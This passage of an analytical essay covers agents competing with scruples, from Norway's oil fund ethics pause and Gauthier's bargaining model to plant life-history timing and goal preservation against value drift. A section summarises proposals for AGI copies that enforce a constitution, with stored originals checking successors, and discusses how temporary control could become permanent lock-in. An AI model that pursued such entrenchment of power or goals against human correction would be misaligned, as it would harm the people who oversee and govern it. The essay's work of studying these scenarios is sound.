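The government also faced foreign pressure. In September 2025, the US State Department said it was "very troubled" that the fund had sold its shares in Caterpillar over the Israeli authorities' use of the company's equipment. The minority Labour government proposed the pause early on 4 November and parliament approved it the same day, Reuters reported in *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*. The vote was 85 to 17, with Labour opposing its usual allies, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund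 Divestments* (2025).

Three days later, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), announced temporary guidelines and a committee to review the rules. Under these guidelines, the Council on Ethics still looks for companies that violate the fund's standards, but it no longer recommends excluding them. The central bank can talk to such companies, vote against their boards or sell its shares in them as an ordinary investment decision. Until a new framework replaces the guidelines, the bank can't make new ethical exclusions, though NBIM notes that it can reverse old ones.

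Norway suspended its oil fund's ethics rules when following them seemed likely to become expensive, but the politicians may have misjudged the cost. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the ethics council in protest, told Bloomberg that the decision "had no root in reality", because the council was not about to recommend selling the big tech companies (*Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025). The government also had a reason unrelated to returns. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, who used to lead NATO, called it "at least a paradox" that Norway relied on the alliance's nuclear weapons and had just ordered warships from the arms manufacturer BAE (*Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules*, Irish Times, 2025).

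Stoltenberg's paradox points to a hidden dependence, in which a group can follow a rule with little sacrifice only because others do what the rule forbids. A pacifist village gives up little by having no army if the next town has one and will defend both. It would give up much more if the town adopted the same rule or began charging for protection.

The committee delivered its report on 15 October 2026. It proposed that the central bank should normally try to influence a company before excluding it (NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). The council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The fund could also buy shares in makers of nuclear weapons from countries allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics reportedly reacted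 furiously to this last proposal (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

The proposals move the fund away from side constraints in Nozick's sense. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that the committee would let economic considerations override ethical ones in some cases. If enough money can outweigh an ethical objection, the objection is one goal among several. But the fund had never been purely rule-bound. The Norwegian parliament had already unanimously given it two equally important ethical objectives, earning returns for present and future generations and avoiding companies that contribute to serious violations.

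The proposals would also change who decides. An agent that sees a rule as an obstacle to its real goal has a reason not to check carefully where the rule applies. Norway's old system limited this danger because an independent council checked where the rule applied and recommended what to do. If the central bank, which is responsible for returns, chooses the response, the rule may cost less simply because the bank applies it less often.

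### Whether honesty pays for itself

Some philosophers and economists think an agent with scruples can recover what it loses by having them, because others will want to deal with it. The philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known version of this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever brings the largest gain in each situation, including breaking agreements. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people who seem likely to keep theirs, even when cheating would bring a larger gain, but does not cooperate with people who seem likely to cheat.

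Suppose people meet in pairs and can either cooperate or cheat. Someone who cheats a cooperating partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets two-thirds, and if neither does, each gets one-third. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, the constrained one is taken in with probability q. The average results are then

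constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximiser does better if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r. If half the population is constrained, they have to recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth are, the ratio has to be above 11. So constrained maximisers do well when they are common and good at recognising each other, but a lone one among skilful liars does badly.

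In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank gave a reason to think that people can spot honesty. He argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people keep promises even when they would gain by cheating, and that these emotions show in faces and voices in ways that are hard to fake. Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked for half an hour in small groups, then played a game with the same structure as Gauthier's and predicted what their partners would do. More than half of the people whom others expected to cheat did cheat, compared with about a quarter of all players. The predictions were well above chance, but many were wrong.

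Frank thought that honest people and cheats would probably continue to coexist. If nearly everyone were honest, nobody would bother to check for cheats, who would then thrive until checking became worthwhile again.

Trust could easily be worth enough to matter in the shipping example. If the scrupulous firm borrows £100 million and lenders charge it half a percentage point less interest because they trust it, it saves £500,000 in the first year, which equals the combined cost of its rules on bribes, working hours and waste oil.

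But the lenders reward only the scruples that protect them. They benefit if the firm keeps its contracts, but they may not care how it handles waste oil. Gauthier's constrained maximisers are also less scrupulous than someone with a real side constraint, because they feel free to cheat a known cheat. Trust is least useful against a rival that does not need partners, such as an army strong enough to take what it wants. It also gives no lasting advantage if the rival can earn the same trust by behaving honestly until cheating would win the whole contest.

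An agent made up of many people may need scruples to keep its members' support. The Norwegian government wrote in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) that broad support for the fund's level of risk is important for keeping to its strategy during financial turbulence. Voters who felt ashamed of the fund might be less willing to leave the money in it. If so, 0.03 points a year could be worth paying to keep them from spending it early, though nobody has measured how much the exclusions contribute to that support.

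### Forbidding the option to everyone

An agent with scruples isn't at a disadvantage if its rivals have to follow the same rules. A law against bribery removes most of the honest firm's disadvantage, and a law against Sunday opening means both bakers close that day.

Christiano (2019), an AI safety researcher, relies on this possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which defends the assumption that a group can copy its rivals' winning moves. He imagines that machines with alien goals own 1 per cent of the world's resources and people own the rest. If the machines spend all their resources on influencing the future and people spend only a tenth of theirs, the machines might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, which the majority could reduce by taxing savers.

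Scruples about how to acquire resources are a more serious problem, because a rival without them could keep pulling ahead. Christiano concedes that strong scruples of this kind probably break the assumption, "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". He expects most of people's short-term preferences to be compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he is not confident. The Norwegian figures fit that expectation, but the shipping firm's refusal to bribe does not.

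Christiano adds that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's bad behaviour, because it can stop the minority. This works only if people who share the scruple hold most of the power. Norway could not have made the rest of the world avoid the companies its fund excluded, and the most powerful country involved objected to one of the exclusions.

Even a majority may act too late. If a group without scruples starts with 1 per cent of all resources and its resources grow 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it will own half after about 230 years. Until the group has a large share, others may not think it worth fighting. Each member of the majority also gains by letting the others enforce the rule, or by quietly breaking it. And some rules are hard to enforce without breaking others. A community that refuses to spy on people may be unable to find out who is secretly doing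 what it has banned.

### When the competition is short

An agent may also decide that it can keep its scruples because the contest will end soon. If it can accept finishing 5 per cent behind, it can bear a gap of 0.03 points a year for about 170 years, but a gap of 0.7 points for only about seven. This reasoning therefore works well for a fund that expects to compete for a few decades under rules like Norway's, but badly for a firm in a trade where bribes are normal, unless the firm's contest will end very soon.

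The end of the contest also has to settle the outcome permanently. If the winners of one ten-year contest carry their gains into the next, the total loss from ten such contests is as large as from one that lasts a century. And in some contests, such as the race to settle space, even a slight lead might decide the outcome.

Short contests can also make forbidden options more valuable. A company with a century to grow can turn down one dishonest contract, because it will have thousands of other chances. In the last week of a close election, a single forged document might decide the result, and a candidate who refuses to use it has no time to win those votes another way.

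## Choosing when to stop accumulating and start spending

An agent that knows when its contest will end can work backwards from that date to decide when to start spending. Plants face a similar problem. A plant can use the material it makes today to grow leaves, which will make more material tomorrow, or to make seeds. If it makes seeds too early, it stays small and produces few of them, but if it only grows leaves, it dies in the autumn without producing any. Life-history theory, the part of biology that studies how organisms divide resources between growth, survival and reproduction, predicts when the plant should switch from leaves to seeds.

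### A plant with one season to live

In *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, Cohen (1971) worked out the best plan for a plant that lives for one growing season. In a simple version of the model, each gram of leaf makes r grams of new material a day. The plant can turn this material into leaves or seeds, and the season ends on day T.

Suppose that on day s the plant has a gram of new material. It can make a gram of seed, or it can make a gram of leaf, which could then produce r grams of seed a day for the remaining T − s days. The leaf is the better investment as long as r(T − s) is greater than 1. The plant should therefore grow nothing but leaves until day

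s = T − 1/r

and make nothing but seeds after that. Doing both at once doesn't help, because a gram always yields more as leaf before that day and more as seed after it.

If r is 0.1 per day and the season lasts 100 days, the switch comes on day 90. The table shows the total seed a plant makes if it starts with one milligram of leaf.

| Day of the switch | Seed made, in grams |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
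| 50 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 5.96 |
| 85 | 7.37 |
| 90 | 8.10 |
| 95 | 6.68 |
| 99 | 1.99 |

A plant that switches five days late produces 18 per cent less seed, while one that switches five days early produces only 9 per cent less. An agent that is unsure of the best date should therefore lean towards switching early.

The final phase lasts 1/r days, however long the season is. Similarly, a charity that may spend only its income, and whose investments earn 5 per cent a year, should reinvest everything until 20 years before its closing date, whether it has been saving for 50 years or 500.

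Most savers can also spend their capital, which shortens the final phase. Cohen's model allows for this, because plants can reuse some of the material in their leaves. If a plant can turn a fraction c of its leaves into seeds at the end, it should switch on day T − (1 − c)/r. With c at 0.3, that is day 93. If it could turn all of its leaves into seeds, it should keep growing until the last day and convert them then. A fund that owns shares is close to this last case, since it can sell them within days. The gardeners are further from it, because their ships and fortresses do not easily turn into gardens.

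### The risk of losing everything first

Now suppose there is a constant chance m each day that an animal eats the plant, and that any seeds it has made are safe. The plant's expected leaf mass grows at a rate of r − m before the switch and shrinks at a rate of m afterwards, so the expected amount of seed is proportional to

e^((r − m)s) × (1 − e^(−m(T − s))).

This is highest when the final phase lasts −ln(1 − m/r)/m days. With r at 0.1 and m at 0.02, that is about 11.2 days, so the switch comes just before day 89. The risk makes little difference here, even though such a plant has only a 14 per cent chance of living for 100 days. It matters more as m approaches r, with the final phase lasting 13.9 days if m is 0.05 and 25.6 days if m is 0.09. If m is at least r, growing first never helps, and the plant should make seeds from the first day.

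The charity that spends only its income would need a final phase of about 25 years instead of 20 if it faced a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its endowment. Such losses happen, and some long-running trusts were stopped before they paid out.

The best time to switch also depends on what else the danger would destroy. *Phenological evolution in annual plants under light competition* (Silva, Hansson and Johansson, 2024) gives a formula that covers losses of both leaves and seeds. If the plant loses 2 per cent of its seeds a day but no leaves, the best final phase is 9.1 days. If it loses both at the same rate, the best final phase is exactly 10 days, the same as with no danger. Gardeners therefore gain nothing by planting early if they expect a war that is as likely to burn their gardens as their ships.

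### Why a patient saver might never spend

If the season never ends, there is no day T − 1/r on which to start spending. Suppose a fund for famine relief earns 5 per cent a year, has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything, and can spend its capital at any time. Waiting another year raises the amount it can expect to spend by about 4 per cent, in year 500 as in year 1. No date is therefore best, because whatever date the trustees choose, a later one would be better. But never spending is the worst option, because the fund would then feed nobody.

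The average outcome differs from the likely one. After 100 years, the fund has a 37 per cent chance of still existing, and if it does, it is 148 times its original size. After 1,000 years, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Trustees who always wait one more year are sure to lose everything eventually, like a gambler who bets everything on every toss of a coin biased in their favour. The paradox is worst for the most patient savers, who do best in economists' models of competition.

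A final date removes the paradox. In the race to settle space, that date might be when someone claims the last reachable galaxy, since the reachable universe is finite. Slowing growth can also remove the paradox. *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* gives the general rule that a plant whose growth rate changes over time should switch from growth to reproduction when its growth rates for all the remaining days add up to 1. Suppose the charity that spends only its income starts with a return of 5 per cent, and the return falls by a hundredth of its current level every year. Under this rule, the charity should reinvest for about 161 years, even with no closing date. By then the return is 1 per cent and the endowment is 55 times its original size.

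A fund that can spend its capital should stop accumulating and start spending when its return falls to the yearly risk of loss. Savers may push the return down to that level themselves, as the patient families do in Ramsey's economy.

Discounting is a less satisfying solution. At a discount rate of d a year, waiting is worthwhile only while r is greater than m + d. With the fund's figures, this still means never spending at a discount rate of 3.9 per cent, and spending everything today at 4.1 per cent. Discounting produces a date in between only if something else, such as the return, changes over time. It would also be odd for people who care equally about every generation to adopt a discount rate just to escape the paradox.

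Organisms that reproduce once and then die do have a reason to discount if no season fixes the age at which they reproduce. *Optimal Semelparity* (Vaupel, Missov and Metcalf, 2013) derives formulas for the best age and size at which to reproduce. In the simplest case, the organism should wait until the growth rate of its potential number of offspring falls to the sum of its death rate and the population's growth rate. In a growing population, early offspring count for more because they start multiplying sooner.

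The paradox also depends on valuing every pound equally. Suppose the monks start with one unit of resources, have the same return and risk as the fund, and get satisfaction according to the ceiling formula, 1 − e^(−R). They should spend after about 20 years, when they have 2.7 units, because further growth would add less to their satisfaction than the risk takes away. An agent with diminishing returns but no ceiling, whose satisfaction grows with ln(1 + R), should wait about a century, until it has around 142 units, and only the linear agent should wait forever.

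### What a saver really earns by waiting

If money does less good later, a saver gains less from waiting than the rate of return suggests. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* models a donor who wants to help poor people whose consumption is growing. It assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so a small gift does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. If recipients' consumption grows by 3 per cent a year and the donor's fund grows by 5 per cent, waiting increases the good the donor can do by only about 2 per cent a year. The essay nevertheless concludes that under current conditions it is better to invest first and give later.

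A gift can also grow after the donor has made it. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it in an index fund at 7 per cent a year. After a century they would have about $8.7 trillion, the same amount the donor would have had by investing the money at that rate. On this view, the donor gains by waiting only to the extent that the donor's investments beat the recipients'. The argument is strong if the donor simply wants poor people to be better off, but weaker if the donor has an unusual aim, because the recipients' descendants might not spend the money on it.

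When to start spending also depends on what others spend. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studied funders who all want the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders do all the early spending, so the patient ones can wait and do all the later spending. Across a variety of circumstances, Trammell found that patient funders invest everything they have for long periods. An agent whose cause has no impatient supporters would have to start spending sooner.

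### Seasons of uncertain length

Few agents know exactly when their contest will end. Cohen found that if the length of the season is random, a plant should shift gradually from growth to seeds, and more gradually the more the length varies. King and Roughgarden (1982), in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants*, also found that gradual plans are best in random seasons, using the geometric mean of a plant's yields (for two yields, the square root of their product). This mean matters because each year's yield multiplies the last one's, so one year without seeds ends a line of plants unless some old seeds survive in the soil.

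Suppose r is again 0.1, and half of all seasons last 80 days and half last 120. The table compares plans for a plant that starts with a milligram of leaf and can't tell in advance how long the season will last.

| Plan | Seed in a short season (g) | Seed in a long season (g) | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow until day 110, then make seeds | 0 | 59.9 | 29.9 | 0 |
| Grow until day 74, then make seeds | 0.98 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
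| Make seeds on days 75 to 80, grow again until day 110, then make seeds | 0.90 | 37.2 | 19.1 | 5.8 |

The first plan has the highest average yield, but the first short season would wipe out any line of plants that followed it. Under the last plan, a plant makes some seeds just before the season might end, then goes back to growing if the season continues. When the season has many possible lengths, this change happens gradually instead of in steps. *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction* finds that the plan with the best long-run growth has a lower average yield than other plans, but its yield varies less and it carries less risk of extinction.

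Whether a saver should hedge in this way depends on what it values. A linear agent in a single contest would choose the first plan. The monks and an agent that has to survive many contests in a row would want to secure something before the first date when they might lose everything.

Conditions can also change during a season. *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes* (Iwasa, 2023) describes a plant in an environment that switches unpredictably between good and bad light. While the plant is small, it should grow in either. Once it passes a critical size, it should grow only in good light and set resources aside for reproduction in bad light. Later still, it should stop growing altogether. Similarly, fruit-fly larvae below a critical weight grow whether or not food is plentiful, but above that weight, starving larvae stop growing and conserve their resources for becoming adults.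 By the same reasoning, a fund that is already large should do more of its spending when investment returns are poor, since it then gives up less growth.

### How well plants and insects fit the rule

Many wasps and bees live in colonies that last one season. Workers gather food but usually leave no offspring, so they are like a plant's leaves, while new queens and males are like its seeds. In 1976 the biologists Macevicz and Oster calculated that a colony should raise only workers at first, then suddenly switch to raising only queens and males. According to *Optimal time--energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, a thesis on the same model, the switch should happen roughly one generation before the season ends, and colonies of two wasp species do switch suddenly. The thesis adds that raising both at once can be best if each additional unit of resources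 yields less than the one before.

Other species switch gradually. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (Mitesser and colleagues, 2007) studies a sweat bee in Bavaria that forages for about 50 days a season. Each day, a worker has a 95 per cent chance of surviving and raises about 0.15 offspring, so the formula for a risky life gives a final phase of about eight days. In the field, colonies raised workers and future queens or males at the same time for about 11 days.

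Mitesser and colleagues found that the sweat bee's overlap can't be explained as insurance against a short season, which is how biologists had usually explained such overlaps. The length of the bee's season has a standard deviation of about five days, and in their model that much variation justifies an overlap of less than five days, and possibly none. A sudden switch already gives some protection, because a colony that has started raising queens before a shortened season ends can still produce some queens. The researchers suggest other causes, such as a limit on how many eggs the queen can lay. Some workers may also put their own reproduction ahead of the colony's, for example by leaving to found their own nests. A human group could have the same problem if members who share its long-term aim start spending their part of its resources early.

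*Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses two Swedish field experiments on plants that live for many years and face the same choice every summer. One experiment took purple loosestrife from 15 places and grew it in a single garden, and the other did the same with goldenrod from eight places. Plants in each garden had the same weather, so differences in flowering time between populations were mostly genetic.

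If all loosestrife grew at the same rate, the T − 1/r rule would predict that plants with a season 70 days longer flower 70 days later. The seasons differed by about 70 days, but average flowering dates differed by only 21. The researchers expected a difference of less than 70 days, because plants from short seasons tend to grow faster. When they let the growth rate fall as the season lengthened, the rule predicted flowering in both species much better. However, they estimated these plants' growth rates from the flowering dates instead of measuring them, then compared the estimates with published rates, which for loosestrife range from under 0.2 to 26 per cent a day. The test therefore supports the general shape of the relationship more than the exact formula.

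The prediction of a sudden switch is less well supported. Silva and colleagues note that in some species the change takes at least a few weeks. *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* (1992) traces the prediction to the assumption that growth and reproduction are independent uses of resources. In McMorris and Ledder's *Optimal allocation of two resources in annual plants* (2025), a plant that needs two kinds of resource does best by growing and making seeds at the same time for a while, then making only seeds.

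### How rivals delay the switch

A plant surrounded by others benefits from growing for longer, because its neighbours will shade it if it stops first. Silva and colleagues calculated the switching date at which no plant could do better by switching earlier or later than the rest. With their standard figures and a season of 100 days, plants that compete for light should switch just after day 83, compared with day 67 for a plant without competitors.

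If every plant waits until day 83, none is taller than its neighbours, and each makes about 18 per cent less seed than if they had all switched on day 67. A plant that switched early on its own would make even less seed. Groups that arm against one another could be in the same position, each knowing that everyone has been accumulating for too long. Unlike plants, they could agree to stop earlier, but each would have to trust the others to keep to the agreement.

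### Spending once or many times

An annual plant puts everything into reproducing once and then dies, while an oak makes acorns every few years for centuries. In 1954 the biologist Lamont Cole pointed out that, for a plant that reproduces every year, living forever is worth only one extra surviving offspring a year. If perennials never die and each leaves nine surviving offspring a year, their population grows tenfold annually, because the parents survive too. Annuals that each leave ten surviving offspring do just as well. One extra offspring seems trivial for a plant that can make thousands of seeds, yet Hughes (2017) notes in *Between semelparity and iteroparity* that organisms that reproduce repeatedly are generally more common than those that reproduce once.

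Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by allowing young plants and adults to have different chances of survival. Teaching notes from Brown University set out the comparison. Let S₁ be a seed's chance of surviving its first year, and S₂ an adult's chance of surviving another year. An annual that makes A seeds leaves A × S₁ plants, and a perennial that makes B seeds leaves B × S₁ + S₂. The two do equally well when

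A − B = S₂/S₁.

If seeds and adults survive equally well, the annual needs one extra seed to match the perennial, as Cole found. If one seed in 100 survives but 80 adults in 100 do, it needs 80 extra.

Annuals can often make those extra seeds because they save nothing for another season. Young (1990) reports that plants that reproduce once make more seed per reproductive episode than plants that reproduce repeatedly. Annuals do best where young plants survive well compared with adults, and several studies find they have an advantage in places with a dry season, according to *Convergent evolution of the annual life history syndrome from perennial ancestors*.

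*Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* adds that in models where each unit of energy always produces the same amount of growth or offspring, the best strategy is always to finish growing and then reproduce in a single burst. Models need some further assumption, such as diminishing returns, to favor repeated reproduction. Real species don't divide sharply between these two strategies. Hughes describes some that usually reproduce once but sometimes survive to reproduce again, and others that spread one bout of reproduction over a long time.

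For a religious order that spends its money on founding new houses, the mother house corresponds to the adult and the new houses to the seedlings. If the mother house is secure and most new houses fail within a few years, the order should found a few at a time and keep enough money to keep the mother house open. If the order expects the king to dissolve the mother house next year, it should put everything into new houses now. Diminishing returns also favour founding houses gradually, since the order may have only a few people each year who could run one well.

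### Where the comparison with plants fails

All of these organisms spend their resources on reproduction, which is what selection favours. Iwasa explains that biologists expect plants to switch at the best time because the variety that reproduces most successfully outcompetes the others. A mutant that never flowers may grow larger than its neighbours, but it leaves no seed, so selection removes its genes and maintains the switch.

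Planting gardens does not produce more gardeners, and any gardeners who keep accumulating instead of planting end up with more land and ships than those who stop. Selection therefore works against the switch from accumulating to planting. Plants show that an inherited programme can delay spending for most of a lifetime and then carry it out, but their spending produces offspring, so their success doesn't show that such a programme would last without that benefit. Plants have also had countless seasons in which selection could correct their timing, while the gardeners may have only one.

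The comparison with plants works better for agents whose spending helps them compete. Each believer the missionary church wins can recruit others, so the church is in almost the same position as a plant. If their gardens attract settlers, the gardeners are somewhere between the church and agents whose spending doesn't help them compete.

If the contest really is over when the gardeners start planting, it does not matter that gardens do not help them compete. If another contest follows, they enter it with only what they have not spent. Suppose they spend half of what they own at the end of each century, while their rivals spend nothing. After five centuries, the gardeners have about 3 per cent of what they would have had if they had planted no gardens.

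## Keeping goals unchanged and paying for it

The gardeners could finish the contest with all their islands and ships and still fail, because by then they might no longer want gardens. Value drift is unwanted change over time in the terminal values of an agent or its lineage. Goal preservation is what an agent does to prevent such change in itself, its successors and anyone who acts for it. This takes time and money. A rival that doesn't care what its successors want can put both into growth instead.

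### How values get lost

In 1631 the royal printers in London left the word "not" out of the seventh commandment and published a Bible that read "Thou shalt commit adultery". The mistake did little harm, because people had plenty of correct Bibles to compare it with. A group that keeps only one copy of its founding purpose cannot catch errors by comparing copies.

Most human values disappear in a more ordinary way, when people die and their children want other things. If people who hold an aim pass it on to 90 per cent of their children, and no outsiders take it up, 12 per cent of their descendants will hold it after 500 years, or about 20 generations, compared with 82 per cent if they pass it on to 99 per cent.

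Delegates can also have aims of their own. The monks may hire a steward who cares more about his nephews than about the monastery. If he diverts a fixed fraction of its income every year, the loss compounds. If he also chooses the next steward, his aims may eventually replace the monks'.

Agents sometimes change themselves on purpose. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers people who could edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot might choose to become unable to doubt, and a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher, and to want to keep that desire, will not want to undo the change. Years of competing might also change what an agent wants without anyone intending it.

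### Telling drift from a change of mind

Suppose the gardeners' descendants come to care about the birds in the gardens as well as the flowers. This is drift unless the founders would have accepted the change after learning how it came about and hearing the reasons for it, in which case it is closer to learning. The descendants' own approval is poor evidence, because nearly every agent approves of its current values. For example, Omohundro's book lover would be pleased with the change after becoming a book burner.

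A series of changes can pass this test at every step and still end somewhere terrible. Suppose each of 50 generations moves 2 per cent of the way towards values the founders would have hated, and each finds its children's views acceptable. If all the steps go in the same direction, the last generation holds those values. If the steps go randomly back and forth, the last generation typically ends up only about 14 per cent of that distance from where the founders started. Selection makes the first pattern more likely because it keeps favouring changes that help a group grow.

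The gardeners can prevent this by comparing each generation with the founders instead of with its parents. But that would also block slow moral learning, which the founders might have welcomed if they had lived through it. Forethought therefore counts an agent's way of reflecting on and revising its values as part of those values. A church, for example, could preserve its procedure for debating doctrine and let the doctrine change. However, checking that a procedure still works properly is harder, because nobody knows in advance what answer it should give.

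### Copies that outvote an error

Digital storage deals very well with copying errors. Suppose an agent keeps three copies of its goals and follows any version that at least two of them share. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that two or three are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

or about 3p² when p is small. If p is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million. With five copies, the failure rate is about 10p³, or one in a hundred million.

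The agent also has to keep repairing the copies. Suppose each has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong every year. If the agent compares them once a year and replaces any that disagrees with the other two, it loses its goals about once in 330,000 years. With monthly comparisons, that falls to about once in four million years. If the agent left the copies alone for 1,000 years, each would have a 63 per cent chance of being wrong and the vote would have a 69 per cent chance of failing, so three copies would be worse than one.

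These figures depend on the errors being independent. A flaw in the copying program, or an enemy who gets into the archive, could ruin every copy at once. If the chance of this is one in a million each year, extra copies cannot reduce the agent's yearly risk below that. Copying also protects only the wording of a goal, not how it is interpreted. Christians have handed down the same Gospels for well over a thousand years and still disagree about what the texts require.

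### Inspectors and immortal rulers

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a way to preserve the interpretation of a constitution too. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. In Forethought's summary, a dominant power would build an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. The power would store copies of this AGI in several places and make all military and police machines follow the constitution. The machines in daily use would learn and change, so the power would restart a stored original from time to time to check that they still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to asking Madison and Hamilton in person what they meant by the American constitution.

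Cistercian monks tried something similar. From the 12th century, their order required each abbot to make a yearly inspection of the houses his own had founded, and all the abbots to meet every year at Cîteaux in Burgundy. The order had to excuse the most distant abbots from some meetings. Distance would be a much greater problem in space, since a colony 1,000 light-years away can't answer a question in less than 2,000 years. Each colony would need its own stored original and a reason to keep consulting it.

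Checking successors before handing over power is safer, because afterwards they can refuse to be checked. But even a small chance of failure at each handover adds up over many handovers. Suppose one candidate in ten has the wrong goals, and a test catches 95 per cent of those without rejecting any good ones. About one in 180 accepted successors then has the wrong goals, so the chance of at least one such successor is about 5 per cent over ten handovers and 43 per cent over 100.

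Decision-makers who lived longer would hand over power less often. Forethought imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind in the 1950s, live indefinitely, and fill the Politburo, army and police with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime might never end.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle last forever, but their values often change greatly. People change their values within a lifetime, and software changes and decays even though it never has to die.

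These examples show that a long life isn't enough, but none of them includes a stored original with the power to correct its successors. A city, for example, can't consult an exact copy of its founders. Old software is a closer comparison, because a program can survive bit for bit and still become useless when the computers and tasks around it change. An agent that freezes its goals may likewise find after 10,000 years that they refer to things that no longer exist.

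### How temporary control could become permanent

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in once most of the uncertainty about its long-run outcome is gone. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, a society might be locked in to a cycle in which two parties alternate in power forever.

Forethought argues that events this century could settle which values persist. Machines might preserve goals reliably, and the usual causes of upheaval might weaken. Inventions would eventually run out, better forecasting would prevent mistakes, and either one power would dominate or strong defences would protect several powers from one another. Rival countries could agree to make all their military machines obey a shared treaty, if each could inspect the other's machines.

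A government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. Suppose it can secure its power for ten years, then use those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Lasting a billion years takes 27 such steps. If each step has a 5 per cent risk of failure, regardless of its length, the government has a 25 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with every step, the chance is about 90 per cent.

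Hanson sees little reason to expect one power with stable values to take over, and notes that such a power would still face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between values might itself stop them from changing. A further difficulty for the case for deferral is that the gardeners must spend resources on checking that their goals haven't changed while they are still competing with the breeders, whereas a power that already dominates the world can devote almost any amount to checking.

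### What a rival saves by letting itself drift

Inspection is the most obvious cost. If the gardeners spend the same share of their income on inspections as the generous family gave away, their growth slows by the same 0.1 percentage points a year. A fixed archive would cost far less, but the gardeners have to inspect more successors and delegates as they grow.

Refusing upgrades can cost far more. Suppose a better design for successors appears every 20 years, and each adds half a percentage point to growth. A rival adopts each one immediately. If the gardeners take ten years to check each design, they have 82 per cent of the rival's wealth after a century. If they can't check the designs and refuse them all, they have 37 per cent, and the gap keeps widening.

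Goal preservation can also slow an agent down when its circumstances change. A change of plan may look to an inspector like a change of purpose. The gardeners may therefore have to argue for years about whether building warships still helps them get gardens, while a rival with no fixed purpose can build warships without that delay.

The last drawback, which is unrelated to growth, is that if the agent starts with the wrong goals, preserving them makes the mistake permanent. The framers of the American constitution barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment of that clause before then. Forethought also worries that people who design their children's values may end moral progress, if that progress depends on children growing up with views their parents didn't choose.

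Suppose some founders think there is a 30 per cent chance that their charter misdescribes what they really want, and a 20 per cent chance that the wrong people will take over if anyone can amend it. If either would ruin the project, and an open group would correct the charter's mistakes, freezing the charter now is the worse choice. They could wait to freeze it until they have learned more, but the people who freeze it then may no longer share the founders' aims.

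### When a rare error grows faster

Even very rare errors matter if the altered descendants grow faster than the originals. Suppose that each year a fraction u of the gardeners' holdings passes to descendants who no longer care about gardens, and that these variants' holdings grow faster by d a year. After T years the variants hold

(u/d) × (e^(dT) − 1)

times as much as the gardeners who kept their goals. With u at one in a billion and d at 0.001, the two draw level after about 13,800 years. The table shows how many years this takes for other values.

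| Variants' growth advantage per year | u is one in a thousand | u is one in a million | u is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 240 | 920 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 points | 690 | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| 0.01 points | 950 | 46,000 | 115,000 |
| None | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

Making errors a million times rarer gives the gardeners a million times as long if variants grow no faster than they do, but only about 20 times as long if variants grow 0.1 points faster. Preserving goals can itself create this advantage, because descendants who stop spending resources on the gardeners' inspections grow exactly 0.1 points faster, even if they have no other strengths.

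The formula describes an average over many separate branches, such as a million colonies. A single agent that can't split, with an error rate of one in a billion per year, has only about a 1 in 72,000 chance of changing at all in 13,800 years.

Removing variants works much better than making them rarer. If the gardeners find variants and take back a fraction m of the variants' holdings each year, where m is greater than d, those holdings level off at u/(m − d) times the gardeners'. With the same u and d, if the gardeners take a century on average to find each variant, the variants' holdings stay at about one ten-millionth of the gardeners'. This only works if the gardeners can defeat the variants they find. They probably can't take a galaxy back from their own descendants if defence in space is so easy that the locusts can't take one from them.

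### What strict churches pay

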